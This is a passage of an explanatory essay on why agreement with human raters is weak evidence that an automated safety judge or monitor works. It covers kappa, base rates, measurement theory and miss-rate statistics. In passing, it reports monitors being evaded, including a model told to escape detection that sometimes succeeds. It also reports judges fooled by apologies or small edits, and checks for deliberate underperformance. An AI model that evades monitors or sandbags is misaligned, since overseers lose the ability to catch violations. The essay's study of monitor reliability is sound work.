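# Why agreement with human raters is weak evidence that an automated safety judge works

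## How are automated safety judges validated against people?

An automated safety judge is a language model, or a smaller classifier, that reads an AI system's output and labels it as safe or as a violation of a safety rule. The rule might forbid giving instructions for making a weapon, using flattery that deepens a lonely user's attachment to a chatbot, or using a password without permission. Some judges return a yes or no. Many return a severity score, say from 1 to 5, and the researcher chooses the score at which an output counts as a violation. People often review outputs themselves when there are only a few hundred, but a single evaluation can now produce millions.

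Developers use judges in three places, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on one of its flagship models, gives examples of each. In benchmark scoring, a model answers a fixed set of prompts, and its score is the share of answers judged safe. In red-teaming, an attacker (a person or another model) tries to get harmful help from the system, and the judge decides whether the attempt worked. OpenAI's version gives the attacker a budget of attempts and counts the defence as successful only if all of them fail, so missing a single harmful reply can cause the judge to count a failed defence as a success. In monitoring, a judge reads live traffic. OpenAI runs such a monitor on all the work Astra does with tools for outside users, and nobody may ever notice a violation that the monitor misses.

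All of this depends on the judge being right. The usual way to show that it is right is to compare it with people.

### The procedure

Most papers make the comparison in much the same way. Researchers first draw a sample of outputs, often around a hundred. A purely random sample might contain hardly any violations. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), a benchmark of whether models hold or abandon a position under attack, instead stratifies its 152-item sample by model and outcome so that both outcomes appear.

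People then label the sample, ideally without seeing the judge's decisions. For *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026), a pilot benchmark of difficult cases, three PhD researchers labelled 50 responses without knowing the judge's label or which model had written the text. Their majority label became the standard for assessing the judge. This method discards disagreement, so an output that two reviewers call safe and the third calls a violation counts simply as safe. Other researchers compare the judge with each person separately and average the results.

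Agreement is the share of outputs on which the judge's label matches the human label. Most papers also report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what two raters would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

A kappa of 0.7 means little by itself, so researchers compare it with the kappa between two people. The reasoning is that a judge is as good as another human reviewer if people agree with it as well as they agree with each other. A panel of judges passed this test in *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), a study of how profit mandates affect models' behaviour. On 100 observations, the panel reached 0.71 with one annotator and 0.81 with the other, compared with 0.68 between the annotators. The judge in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* also reached 0.71 but fell well short, because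 the three researchers agreed with each other at 0.95. In *Beyond Social Pressure*, the judge's 0.405 to 0.469 looks like parity because the two annotators reached only 0.395 on the 30 items they shared. The paper attributes the low scores to ambiguous cases near the boundary rather than to the judge. That may well be right, but parity with people who disagree so much is an easy standard to meet.

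Once the judge has passed, it labels everything else on its own.

### The table behind the numbers

A two-by-two table shows the counts that make up an agreement figure. Suppose a researcher collects 100 outputs, and assume for now that the researcher knows which 50 are violations.

| | Violation | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags it | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Judge passes it | 10 | 45 | 55 |
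| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The researcher set prevalence, the share of outputs that are violations, at 50% in this sample. Sensitivity is the share of violations that the judge flags, which is 40 of 50, or 80%, so the miss rate is 20%. Specificity is the share of safe outputs that the judge leaves unflagged, which is 45 of 50, or 90%, so the false-alarm rate is 10%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are violations, which is 40 of 45, or 89%. Because precision depends on counts from both violations and safe outputs, it changes whenever the researcher changes the proportion of violations in the sample. The judge matches the true label on 85 of the 100 outputs, and kappa is 0.70, which is close to what many published validations report.

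Another judge might flag 45 of the 50 violations and 10 of the 50 safe outputs. It would also be right 85 times in 100, with the same kappa of 0.70, but it would miss half as many violations. A reader who sees only the agreement figures can't tell the two judges apart.

*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Google's Gemini models, reports the confusion-matrix cells for a real judge. The human consensus was that 9 of 73 responses were sycophantic. The judge flagged 6 of the 9 and raised no false alarms, so it agreed with people on 70 of 73 responses, or 96%, while missing a third of the violations. That one-third is a rough figure at best, because it is based on only nine violations and the raters were not independent of the paper's author.

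The worked example assumed that the true labels were known, but no researcher has them, so researchers use human labels instead. If a reviewer and the judge both miss a violation, the output counts as a safe one that the judge correctly passed, and agreement goes up. If the judge catches a violation that the reviewer missed, it counts as a false alarm. Sensitivity computed this way is the share of human flags that the judge reproduces, which matches true sensitivity only to the extent that the human labels are correct.

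### Three validations from 2026

Three studies from 2026 relied on an automated judge for nearly all their data. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues) tests whether reasoning models write harmful things in their intermediate reasoning even when the final answer is harmless. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues) is a benchmark of harmful social behaviour by chatbots, such as flattery and claims to have feelings. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth) measures how a developer's standing instructions change whether a model complies, refuses or does something in between.

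| Study | Outputs that people labelled | Judge–human kappa | Human–human kappa | Verdicts or texts left to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 80 | 0.708 (reasoning), 0.741 (answers) | 0.623, 0.683 | about 1.2 million texts |
| Huang and colleagues, first check | 90 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 91,263 verdicts |
| Huang and colleagues, second check | 180 | 0.65 | 0.73 | the same |
| Gupta and Tanwisuth | 105 | 0.564 | none (one rater) | 2,455,391 texts |

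Li and colleagues had two judges, Claude-4.5-Haiku and Gemini-Flash-3, score each text from 1 to 5 on twenty safety principles, counting 4 or more as unsafe. Three people did the same for 80 texts. The team balanced those texts across its categories of failure, but it describes failures in the full data as sparse "tail events". The check also provides less evidence than its 1,600 scores suggest, because the twenty scores for one text are hardly independent. For example, a text about poisoning somebody will probably score 1 on intellectual property whoever reads it, so many of the agreements are easy.

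In the main experiment, a text counts as unsafe only if the mean of the two judges' scores is at least 4, so an unsafe text is missed if one judge gives it a 5 and the other a 2. The published kappas are averages over pairs of one judge and one person, so they describe a slightly different scoring method from the one that produced the results.

Huang and colleagues showed each of 90 responses to two of six annotators, who decided whether it broke one stated design requirement. The judge, Claude-Opus-4.6, agreed with the annotators 86.7% of the time, and they agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. Across the whole benchmark, the judge found a violation in about 46% of checks, so a sample from it should be split about evenly between violations and non-violations. Violations are much rarer in real conversations. To get enough of them, the team filtered 1.4 million English prompts from a public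 archive of ChatGPT conversations down to 322, then added 647 rewritten prompts that were more likely to provoke a violation.

The second check used 20 responses for each of nine requirements and found weaknesses that were not visible in the pooled figure. On flattery, the judge agreed with people 70% of the time, while people agreed with each other 90% of the time. Two other models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, also judged all the responses. The judges ranked the tested models almost identically (the rank correlation between any two judges was at least 0.96), but they reported different violation rates. For tactics that prolong a conversation, GPT-5.4 flagged 79.3% of responses and Claude-Opus-4.6 flagged 49.3%. The usual level of agreement was enough here to tell which models break the rules more, but not how often any model breaks them.

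The human check by Gupta and Tanwisuth is the most limited, and they are the most candid about its limits. Their judge, built on the small model Llama-3.1-8B, sorted responses into six kinds of behaviour rather than into violations and safe outputs. One person labelled 105 responses, about one for every 23,000 automated labels, and matched the final automated label on 72 (68.6%). All 105 came from three frontier models, which supplied under half a percent of the outputs. The rest of the outputs came from ten open-weight models and have no human labels.

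Agreement varied widely with the label the rater had chosen. The judge matched 35 of the 38 responses that the rater called compliance, but only 5 of the 27 that the rater called safe help, meaning limited assistance such as a harmless alternative to a dangerous request. It labelled 15 of the other 22 as plain compliance. When Gupta and Tanwisuth reviewed all the disagreements, they found that sometimes the judge's label fit the rubric better and sometimes the rater's did. They therefore treat 68.6% as agreement with one person, not as the judge's accuracy. Li and colleagues make a stronger claim for their own pipeline, calling it "a reliable proxy for human safety judgments".

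### Practice at the laboratories

The leading laboratories have published checks of a similar size, and some of a different kind. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025; a different Gupta) describes an Anthropic tool that generates test scenarios for a chosen behaviour and has a model score each transcript from 1 to 10. The team labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared the scores of eleven candidate judges with their own. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with a rank correlation of 0.86. The 40 transcripts covered twelve behaviours, so three or four each, while the benchmarks published with the tool contain about 19,000 transcripts. The team acknowledges that Opus 4.1 probably had an advantage, because they had refined the judge's prompts by studying that model's failures.

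Gupta and colleagues at Anthropic also concede that nobody knows how common these behaviours are in the models under test, so they added a check that needs no human labels. They instructed models to show a particular quirk and compared their scores with those of the same models without the instruction. The instructed models scored higher for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed just as much.

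In other cases, people review only what the judge has flagged. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reports automated safety scores and adds that staff read the flagged content and found that it was overwhelmingly either false positives or not egregious. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, describes a similar process in which a model graded 1,000 random transcripts of dangerous-capability tests for signs of deliberate underperformance, and a researcher followed up by hand on those with worrying scores. Such reviews show how many flags were false alarms, but they don't catch violations that the judge passed.

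OpenAI tests its monitors for misses. Its card describes measurements of their recall (sensitivity), including tests in which the model is told to escape detection. The card reports that Astra sometimes succeeds.

### Why researchers keep doing it

Checking a judge against people requires few human labels. *EUDAIMONIA* used 90 responses, each labelled by two people, to validate a judge that gave 91,263 verdicts. Kappa also gives papers on different subjects a common scale, with customary names for its ranges (0.61 to 0.80 is usually called "substantial"). The check does reject bad judges, since a judge that cannot reproduce people's verdicts even on a balanced sample deserves little trust. In the second check by Huang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 reached a kappa of only 0.44 with the annotators, against 0.65 for Claude-Opus-4.6, and the comparison for *Bloom* marked two of the eleven candidates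 as less suitable.

But monitors are used where violations are rare. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra and had a monitor grade the results for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. The monitor flagged 34 tasks (0.063%) at severity 3 or above. A random sample of 100 tasks would most likely contain no such flag, and the count excludes any violations the monitor missed. A judge that agrees with people on 80 or 100 chosen outputs therefore may not catch a rare, severe violation among tens of thousands.

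## What makes a human rating a good or bad standard of validity?

All of these checks treat the human label as the standard. Psychologists long validated mental tests the same way, by comparing scores with the opinion of a teacher or psychiatrist, and since the 1950s they have argued about how much such a comparison proves. They distinguish reliability, which is a measurement's consistency across repetitions or raters, from validity, which is harder to define. The textbook chapter *Validity* quotes the 2014 American professional standards for testing, under which a test is valid for a particular purpose to the extent that theory and research findings back up what people conclude from its scores.

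### The criterion needs validating too

In the earliest and simpler view, a test was valid if its scores predicted a criterion, an outside standard such as later college grades. The American psychologist Edward Cureton gave the classic statement of this view in 1951, defining validity as the correlation between test scores and the "true" criterion score, meaning the criterion with its random error removed. Once a researcher has chosen the criterion, only the calculation remains. The method is sound when people care about the criterion for its own sake. A college that wants to know who will earn good grades needs only to compare its entrance test scores with later grades.

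A safety team wants to know whether outputs break the rule, and it uses human labels because it has nothing better. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) deals with this situation. Its subject is the construct, meaning the property that a test is supposed to measure. For a safety judge, the construct is the harmfulness or rule-breaking of an output.

Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a psychologist who suspects that patients who count the dots in a certain test figure are compulsively rigid, and who checks this against a psychiatrist's ratings. One patient doesn't count the dots, but the psychiatrist has rated him as rigid. The psychiatrist explains that the man was easygoing on the whole but leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter. Counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters. If the test and the psychiatrist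 generally agree, Cronbach and Meehl conclude only that both pick up some common factor. Calling the psychiatrist's rating "the criterion" gives it no extra authority unless someone has already shown that it measures rigidity well.

To show that a criterion is valid, a psychologist would need a better criterion, and then a still better one to check that. Cronbach and Meehl borrow the phrase "infinite frustration" for this regress. They propose collecting many kinds of evidence instead of looking for a single ultimate standard. They imagine a test of anxiety that correlates with sweating under threat of a failed exam, with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. The low correlations are as useful as the others because they count against the idea that the test measures academic ambition. A safety judge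 could be validated in a similar way, using human labels along with other evidence, such as a chemist's finding that the flagged instructions would work and evidence that the verdicts don't vary with the length or tone of the reply.

Fallible human ratings can still be a good place to start. People first judged temperature by touch, and they trusted early thermometers partly because the readings roughly matched what they felt. Thermometers then proved much more consistent than touch (samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading), and physicists eventually explained why they worked. People no longer reject a thermometer reading because it differs from what they feel. Cronbach and Meehl give a similar account of Binet's intelligence scale, which psychologists first valued because its scores tended to match schoolteachers' judgments. By 1955, if three teachers called a child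 with an IQ of 135 stupid, psychologists looked for what had distorted the teachers' judgment.

A safety judge might become more accurate than its reviewers, as thermometers became more accurate than touch, and it might be right in some of its disagreements with them. But people came to trust thermometers over touch because of evidence that didn't depend on touch. A judge supported only by its agreement with reviewers lacks such evidence, as the first thermometers did. When the criterion is crude, a very close match can even be a bad sign. Cronbach and Meehl remark that an intelligence item correlating 0.95 with age among elementary-school children would be suspect, since it would measure little besides age. A judge of chemical-weapons advice should be suspect for a similar reason if it almost perfectly reproduces the verdicts of people who know no chemistry.

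### Messick's two threats

Four decades later, Samuel Messick of the Educational Testing Service combined the various kinds of validity into one concept. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), he argues that validity is a property of how people interpret and act on scores, rather than of the test itself. A correlation with a criterion is one piece of evidence among others, and it helps only if the researcher can say what both sets of scores mean.

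On this view, people can validate only a particular use of a safety judge's verdicts, not the judge itself. For example, the verdicts that Huang and colleagues collected can support a ranking of chatbots even if they can't support an estimate of any chatbot's violation rate.

Messick names two general threats to validity, and both apply to safety judges.

Construct underrepresentation means an assessment leaves out part of what it should measure. Suppose a judge's rubric has categories for violence, hate speech, weapons, drugs and suicide. A reply that flatters a lonely user into depending on the chatbot fits none of them, so the judge passes it.

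Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores vary consistently with something other than the construct. For example, a judge might be more likely to pass a harmful reply when it opens with an apology. Messick describes a form of this in school testing that he calls construct-irrelevant easiness, where a pupil who already knows the reading passage gets a score too high for their reading ability. The apology similarly makes a harmful reply more likely to pass without making it any safer.

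Agreement with human raters is a poor way to detect that a judge's rubric omits a harm. Raters who use the same rubric have no category for that harm either. If the rubric omits flattery, for example, both the raters and the judge will pass a flattering reply, and the researcher will count a match.

If apologies sway the judge but not the human reviewers, the two will disagree and the agreement figure will fall, provided the sample contains some violations that come with an apology. If apologies sway both, the figure will rise. Comparing a judge with human reviewers is therefore worth doing because it can expose faults that only the judge has, but it cannot expose faults they share.

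Messick admits that deciding what is irrelevant can be contentious. For example, skill in explaining mathematics contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of a broader "mathematical power". Similarly, tone is irrelevant to whether a reply contains a working recipe for a nerve agent, but it is most of what a safety judge should assess under a rule against flattery. A team therefore has to define the rule before it can call any influence on the verdict an error.

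### Does the violation cause the verdict?

Critics find Messick's account too broad to use easily. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that the account spreads validity over so many considerations that nobody can say where a researcher has established it, and that it gives little help in working out what the construct is. The paper is about benchmarks of model abilities, but it counts morality among the constructs for which this is a serious problem, and harmfulness is hardly any easier to define.

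*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Correlation is not enough. Tall people tend to be heavier, but a bathroom scale doesn't measure height. The paper concludes that researchers should study how the attribute affects the scores, instead of how it relates to other attributes.

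For a safety judge, the definition raises two questions. The first is whether there is a fact about whether the output breaks the rule. There plainly is one when the output is a set of instructions that either would or wouldn't produce a poison. For an insult, the fact may consist partly in how people react, and if so, the human label has a better claim to be the standard. The second question is whether that fact affects the judge's verdict. If a researcher removes the dangerous step from a recipe and changes nothing else, the verdict should change.

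A human label is a good standard to the extent that the violation itself determines it. A specialist who flags a recipe for poison because they can see it would work meets that condition. A tired contractor who flags anything containing the word "poison" doesn't, even if the two agree on most of the sample.

Borsboom's definition is stricter than a correlation because it requires violations to cause the judge's flags, but it is very lenient about how many violations the judge misses. A judge that detects only one violation in twenty could satisfy it, because violations do cause some of its flags. A team that relies on the judge to catch violations therefore needs to know its sensitivity as well as whether it measures the right thing.

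Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, ran an experiment close to the one that Borsboom's definition calls for. Their construct was scientific overclaiming, which means claiming more than the evidence supports. They made small edits, some of which changed only the wording, length or format. Others changed how far the claim went, for example from "may improve performance in one river basin" to "improves performance in all basins". Human annotators, rather than a model, decided whether an edit made the claim stronger or broader.

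Across seven judges at comparable settings, the verdict stayed the same after 94.5% of the edits that should have made no difference, but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. Chen and colleagues prove that neither figure limits the other. A judge that returns the same verdict on everything would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, so tests showing that a judge ignores length and formatting don't show whether it notices changes that matter. The 31.9% figure isn't direct evidence about safety judges, since overclaiming in a research abstract is subtler than most violations. But the experiment does show that a judge can give consistent verdicts while missing most of the changes it is meant to detect.

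### Perfect agreement about the wrong thing

Two raters can be perfectly reliable and share the same error. Suppose a reviewer and a judge both flag every rude output and pass every polite one, whatever it contains. In a sample of 100 outputs, 50 are violations:

| | Violation | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rude: both flag it | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Polite: both pass it | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

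The judge and the reviewer agree on 100% of cases, and Cohen's kappa is 1. Rudeness correlates with rule-breaking in this sample, so the judge also looks competent when checked against the actual violations, with a sensitivity of 80%. Then the developer trains the model to be courteous, and every violation in the next batch is polite. The judge's sensitivity falls to zero, while its agreement with the reviewer stays at 100%.

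Real human labels can follow surface features to some degree. Chen and colleagues built predictors that use only the surface form of a text and tested them on five public sets of labels that researchers use to check judges. The predictors reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a benchmark in which people choose between two chatbot answers. A judge could therefore match many of these labels without understanding the answers. The result doesn't prove that people voted for surface form, because a better answer may also be longer or tidier.

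Classical test theory, the standard statistical model of test scores, gives a more exact form to the ceiling that researchers take from human–human agreement. It treats each rating as a true score plus random error. Despite its name, a rater's true score for an output is only the average rating that this rater would give it over endless repetitions, so a rater who always marks rudeness has true scores for rudeness. If the random errors of the judge (J) and the human (H) are independent, they can only dilute the correlation between the two:

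r(J,H) = r(true J, true H) × √(reliability of J × reliability of H)

The correlation between the true scores cannot exceed 1, so the observed correlation cannot exceed the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Psychologists call this the attenuation bound.

The bound explains a result that might otherwise look like superhuman judgment. In *The Profit Alignment Problem*, the panel of judges agreed with each annotator more closely than the two annotators agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.68). A judge can do this simply by being more consistent than a person. If we treat 0.68 as the reliability of one annotator, a perfectly consistent judge could reach √0.68, or about 0.82, with each of them. This calculation treats kappa as a correlation. The two are not quite the same, but for two labels they are equal when one rater uses each label as often as the other does.

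If a judge reaches the bound, the formula implies that its true scores correlate perfectly with the reviewers' true scores. The judge is then measuring whatever the reviewers consistently respond to, which is politeness in the example of the rude and polite outputs. Adding reviewers wouldn't fix this. By another standard formula, averaging the ratings of five annotators whose ratings correlate with each other at 0.68 gives a combined rating with a reliability of 0.91, because their random errors cancel. But if all five are marking rudeness, the average just measures rudeness very precisely.

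The reliabilities in the bound also depend on which outputs the researcher collected. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) demonstrates this with a related coefficient, KR-20, which measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the responses. Zhu wrote 210 short science answers with known contents, so the correct verdict on each of ten checklist items was certain without a human rater. Claude Haiku 4.5 then marked the answers. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, the model got 4.72% of the items wrong, and its verdicts had a KR-20 of 0.5223. The correct verdicts for those answers had a KR-20 of 0.5231.

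Zhu points out that the near-tie is partly a coincidence, because the judge's errors clustered in a way that raised the coefficient. The simulations are better evidence. With the error rate held at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality, because coefficients of this family shrink when responses are close in quality and grow when they are spread out. A researcher who balances a sample between clear violations and clearly safe outputs will therefore tend to get higher figures from the same judge and the same reviewers. The coefficient also did not show the direction of the errors. The judge credited answers with 10.4% of the points they lacked but denied them only 0.1% of the points they contained.

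### Measurement theory applied to model judges

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, apply these ideas to language model judges in general. They observe that researchers have mostly defended these judges by convergent validity, which means that a new measure correlates with an established measure of the same construct. That defence requires someone to have validated the established measure, and Chehbouni and colleagues argue that nobody has properly validated human ratings of text. They cite a review of twenty years of such ratings, which found vague instructions and no shared definitions of the qualities being rated.

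Their best illustration is SummEval, a set of human ratings of news summaries that many papers use to validate judges. The original annotators rated fluency by comparing five summaries at a time. Three later papers each used a different prompt to have their judges rate fluency. One prompt gave no definition, another used a new one, and the third kept the original definition but labelled the bottom of the scale "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. The scales differed too. With such differences, a high correlation between the judge's ratings and the human ratings doesn't show what both were measuring.

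For safety, they discuss judges such as Llama Guard, which work as live filters and sort text into a company's fixed list of harms. In experiments they cite, adding an apology to unsafe text made judges more likely to call it harmless, and small changes to harmful outputs got up to 100% of them past a judge. They infer that these judges rely on loose proxies for harm, such as whether a reply sounds like a refusal.

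The argument comes from a position paper that draws on a selective reading of the literature and presents no new data. Its evidence against human ratings comes mostly from qualities like fluency, which are vaguer than many safety rules. Separate evidence is needed to show whether reviewers misapply a rule against weapons instructions. If the human standard is unvalidated, agreement with it proves little, but the judge could still be right. The apology experiments are stronger evidence because they don't depend on the quality of human labels. An apology leaves the harm in place, so a verdict that changes because of it is a mistake.

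Chehbouni and colleagues also apply their own terms inconsistently. They first assign systematic errors to validity and random errors to reliability. Later they classify a judge's preference for long answers and its vulnerability to adversarial tricks as reliability failures, although both are systematic, and the apology effect as a validity failure. A preference for whichever answer comes first is a borderline case, since shuffling the order turns it into noise. The distinction matters because the two kinds of error need different remedies. A team can reduce random error by running the judge ten times and averaging the results, but if an apology skews the judge's result every time, the average will be wrong too.

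### From a verdict to a decision

Michael Kane, another measurement theorist, offered a more practical way to organise this. A researcher writes out the whole argument that leads from a score to a decision, one inference at a time, and then looks for evidence for each inference. Kane's inferences are, in order, scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. For a safety judge, they are roughly as follows.

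| Inference | What the researcher claims | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Output to verdict | The judge labels a sampled output as a reviewer with the same rubric would | **Agreement with reviewers** |
| Verdict to violation | Outputs with that label really do, or don't, break the rule as defined | Tests of the reviewers' own accuracy, and of what the rubric leaves out |
| Sample to deployment | The judge's error rates also hold for the outputs it will meet in use | Samples of live traffic, and tests on each kind of violation likely to occur there |
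| Error rates to decision | Those rates are good enough for the decision at hand | Prevalence, and the costs of a miss and a false alarm |

Agreement supports the inference in the first row, and only for the kinds of output in the sample. Suppose a judge checks whether a coding agent uses passwords without permission, and agrees with reviewers on 96 of 100 transcripts. If the reviewers skimmed the long logs and missed a password that the agent read from a settings file, the second inference fails. If testers staged the violations and the agent announced each step, the third may fail, because an agent in real use may use a password without mentioning it. A miss rate of 20% might be tolerable for comparing two versions of the agent, but not for an alarm that protects a customer database.

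In Kane's scheme the inferences form a chain, so the conclusion fails if any one of them does. Raising the judge's kappa from 0.7 to 0.9 doesn't support the other three. Li and colleagues' claim that their judges are a reliable proxy for human safety judgments concerns the first inference, and their 80 labelled texts are relevant evidence for it. Using the same judges to report how often models produce unsafe text also requires the second and third inferences. The third is especially hard to support with a deliberately balanced sample.

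## What does overall agreement show when violations are rare?

In this section, we assume that human labels are always right. A judge can still miss every violation and agree with human reviewers almost all the time, because almost everything it evaluates is safe.

### How much each kind of error counts

A judge can match the human label by flagging a violation or by passing a safe output. Weighting its sensitivity and its specificity by how common violations and safe outputs are gives

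agreement = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

Agreement is therefore an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the proportions of violations and non-violations in the sample. When half the sample is violations, the two count equally. When only 0.1% is violations, sensitivity has a weight of 0.001. If a judge went from catching no violations to catching all of them, with the same specificity, its agreement would rise by 0.1 percentage points.

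Take 100,000 outputs, of which 100 are violations, and three possible judges:

| Judge | Violations caught | False alarms | Agreement | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags anything | 0 of 100 | 0 of 99,900 | 99.90% | no flags |
| 90% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 90 of 100 | 999 of 99,900 | 98.99% | 8.3% |
| 90% sensitivity, 99.9% specificity | 90 of 100 | about 100 of 99,900 | 99.89% | 47.4% |

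The judge that never flags anything has the highest overall agreement with human raters. Even the third judge, which makes a tenth as many false alarms as the second, scores a hundredth of a point lower.

With 100 violations among 100,000 outputs, 99.9% agreement means 100 disagreements. These could all be misses or all be false alarms, so the judge's sensitivity could be anything from 0 to 100%. Agreement guarantees some sensitivity only above that level. At 99.95% there are 50 disagreements, so the judge must have caught at least half of the violations. Guaranteeing 90% sensitivity would take 99.99% agreement. Much lower agreement is enough to limit false alarms, since 99% agreement allows at most 1,000 among the 99,900 safe outputs. When violations are rare, overall agreement therefore reflects specificity almost entirely.

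### Tests that do worse than the base rate

Clinical psychologists met this problem in the 1950s. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued that a diagnostic test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rate alone would. For a rare illness, using the base rate alone means calling everybody healthy. A test can identify sick people much better than chance and still fail this standard if its false alarms outnumber the cases it finds. They complained that readers could hardly evaluate most published tests, partly because base rates were "virtually never reported".

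For a safety judge, the comparison is with the judge that never flags. Each correct flag gains one match over passing everything, and each false alarm loses one. A judge therefore beats the silent one on agreement only if more than half of its flags are right. In terms of error rates, the condition is

sensitivity ÷ false-alarm rate > (1 − prevalence) ÷ prevalence

In a balanced sample the right-hand side is 1, so any judge better than guessing passes. At 0.1% prevalence it is 999, so a judge with 90% sensitivity passes only if its false-alarm rate is below about 0.09%. A judge can therefore easily pass in a balanced validation sample but fail in use, where violations are rare.

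Meehl and Rosen also saw colleagues treat a sign's sensitivity as if it were its predictive accuracy, according to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*. This confusion helps to hide the problem. The second judge in the table flags 90% of violations, but only 8% of the items it flags are violations.

### How rare are violations in practice?

A prevalence of 0.1% is realistic for some behaviours. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to classify about 1.5 million random conversations from one week of Anthropic's consumer chatbot traffic in December 2025. In 0.076% of them, the models found severe "reality distortion potential", which includes an assistant confirming a user's delusion or presenting fabricated information.

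At that prevalence, a judge that never flags would agree with perfect labels on 99.92% of conversations. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would agree on 98.99%. Over the whole collection, this second judge would find about 1,030 of the 1,140 severe cases and raise about 15,000 false alarms, so about 6% of its flags would be right.

The 0.076% itself comes from an automated judge. Because the classifiers rated so few conversations as severe, their false-alarm rate for that category can't be above about 0.076%, which is far better than the 1% in the example. But a false-alarm rate of 0.04% would make more than half of those severe ratings wrong, and the human check could not rule that out. One person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, and the main classifier, Claude Opus 4.5, gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. A confusion between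 "moderate" and "severe" counts as a success in the second figure, although the published prevalence depends on that boundary.

Missed cases would make the true prevalence higher than the estimate. Sharma and colleagues first used a cheaper model to discard irrelevant conversations, and in a separate test that model discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full classifiers rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. The true prevalence could therefore be lower or higher than 0.076%.

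Other behaviours are probably rarer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives initial estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. Harmful replies to these user messages are rarer still, since the model answers many of them acceptably. At a rate of 0.01%, fewer than one in a hundred flags from the judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would be correct. OpenAI compares its problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

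For the most severe behaviour, we may have no prevalence to put into the formula. The trade news site IT Brief UK reported on a monitor that OpenAI ran for five months over tens of millions of internal coding sessions. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, many of them deliberate tests, and no real conversation reached the top severity level. That is reassuring if the monitor can recognise such a case, but a monitor that could never give the top rating would also have found none.

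### How many violations does a random sample contain?

A team could instead count the judge's misses directly on a random sample of outputs from real use, but it would have difficulty finding enough violations. At 0.1% prevalence, a random sample of 1,000 outputs contains one violation on average, and about 37% of such samples contain none (0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37). A sample of 100, which is closer to the usual size of a published check, contains none about 90% of the time. If a sample has no violations, the judge's agreement with raters is just its specificity on that sample, which doesn't show how often it misses violations.

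Suppose a team collects 30 violations and the judge flags every one. The observed miss rate is zero, but a judge with a true miss rate of *m* would catch all 30 with probability (1 − *m*)³⁰. That probability is 5% when *m* is 9.5%, so the perfect result is still compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 10% at the usual 95% confidence level.

The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. If an event has not happened in *n* trials, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise take a short run of operations without a complication as proof that it doesn't happen. For a judge's misses, *n* is the number of violations, not the total number of outputs labelled. If a team labels 30,000 random outputs, of which about 30 are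 violations, and finds no misses, *n* is about 30.

Labelling those 30,000 outputs would take one person 500 hours at a minute each. The sample would still have nearly an even chance of containing fewer than 30 violations, and a team that wants to be 95% sure of getting 30 needs about 40,000 outputs. Lowering the upper limit on the miss rate to 1% would require the judge to catch 300 violations out of 300, and finding that many would mean labelling about 300,000 random outputs.

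The upper limit is also a poor number to plan with. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits in later predictions or decisions can backfire. A team that assumes a 10% miss rate after 30 catches out of 30 is using nearly the highest rate consistent with the data. If it instead treats every miss rate as equally likely before seeing the data, its average estimate afterwards is 1 in 32, or about 3%. Another conventional starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 1.6%. With so little data, the choice of starting assumption changes the estimate by a factor of two. The paper advises using whatever is already known, which for a safety team might be the miss rates of similar judges on similar violations.

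### What a balanced sample fixes

Most researchers avoid having to label a very large sample by collecting violations on purpose. With 50 violations and 50 safe outputs, the judge that never flags agrees with people only 50% of the time, and the judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity agrees about 94.5% of the time, so the useless judge no longer scores higher. There are also enough violations to estimate, at least roughly, how many a judge misses.

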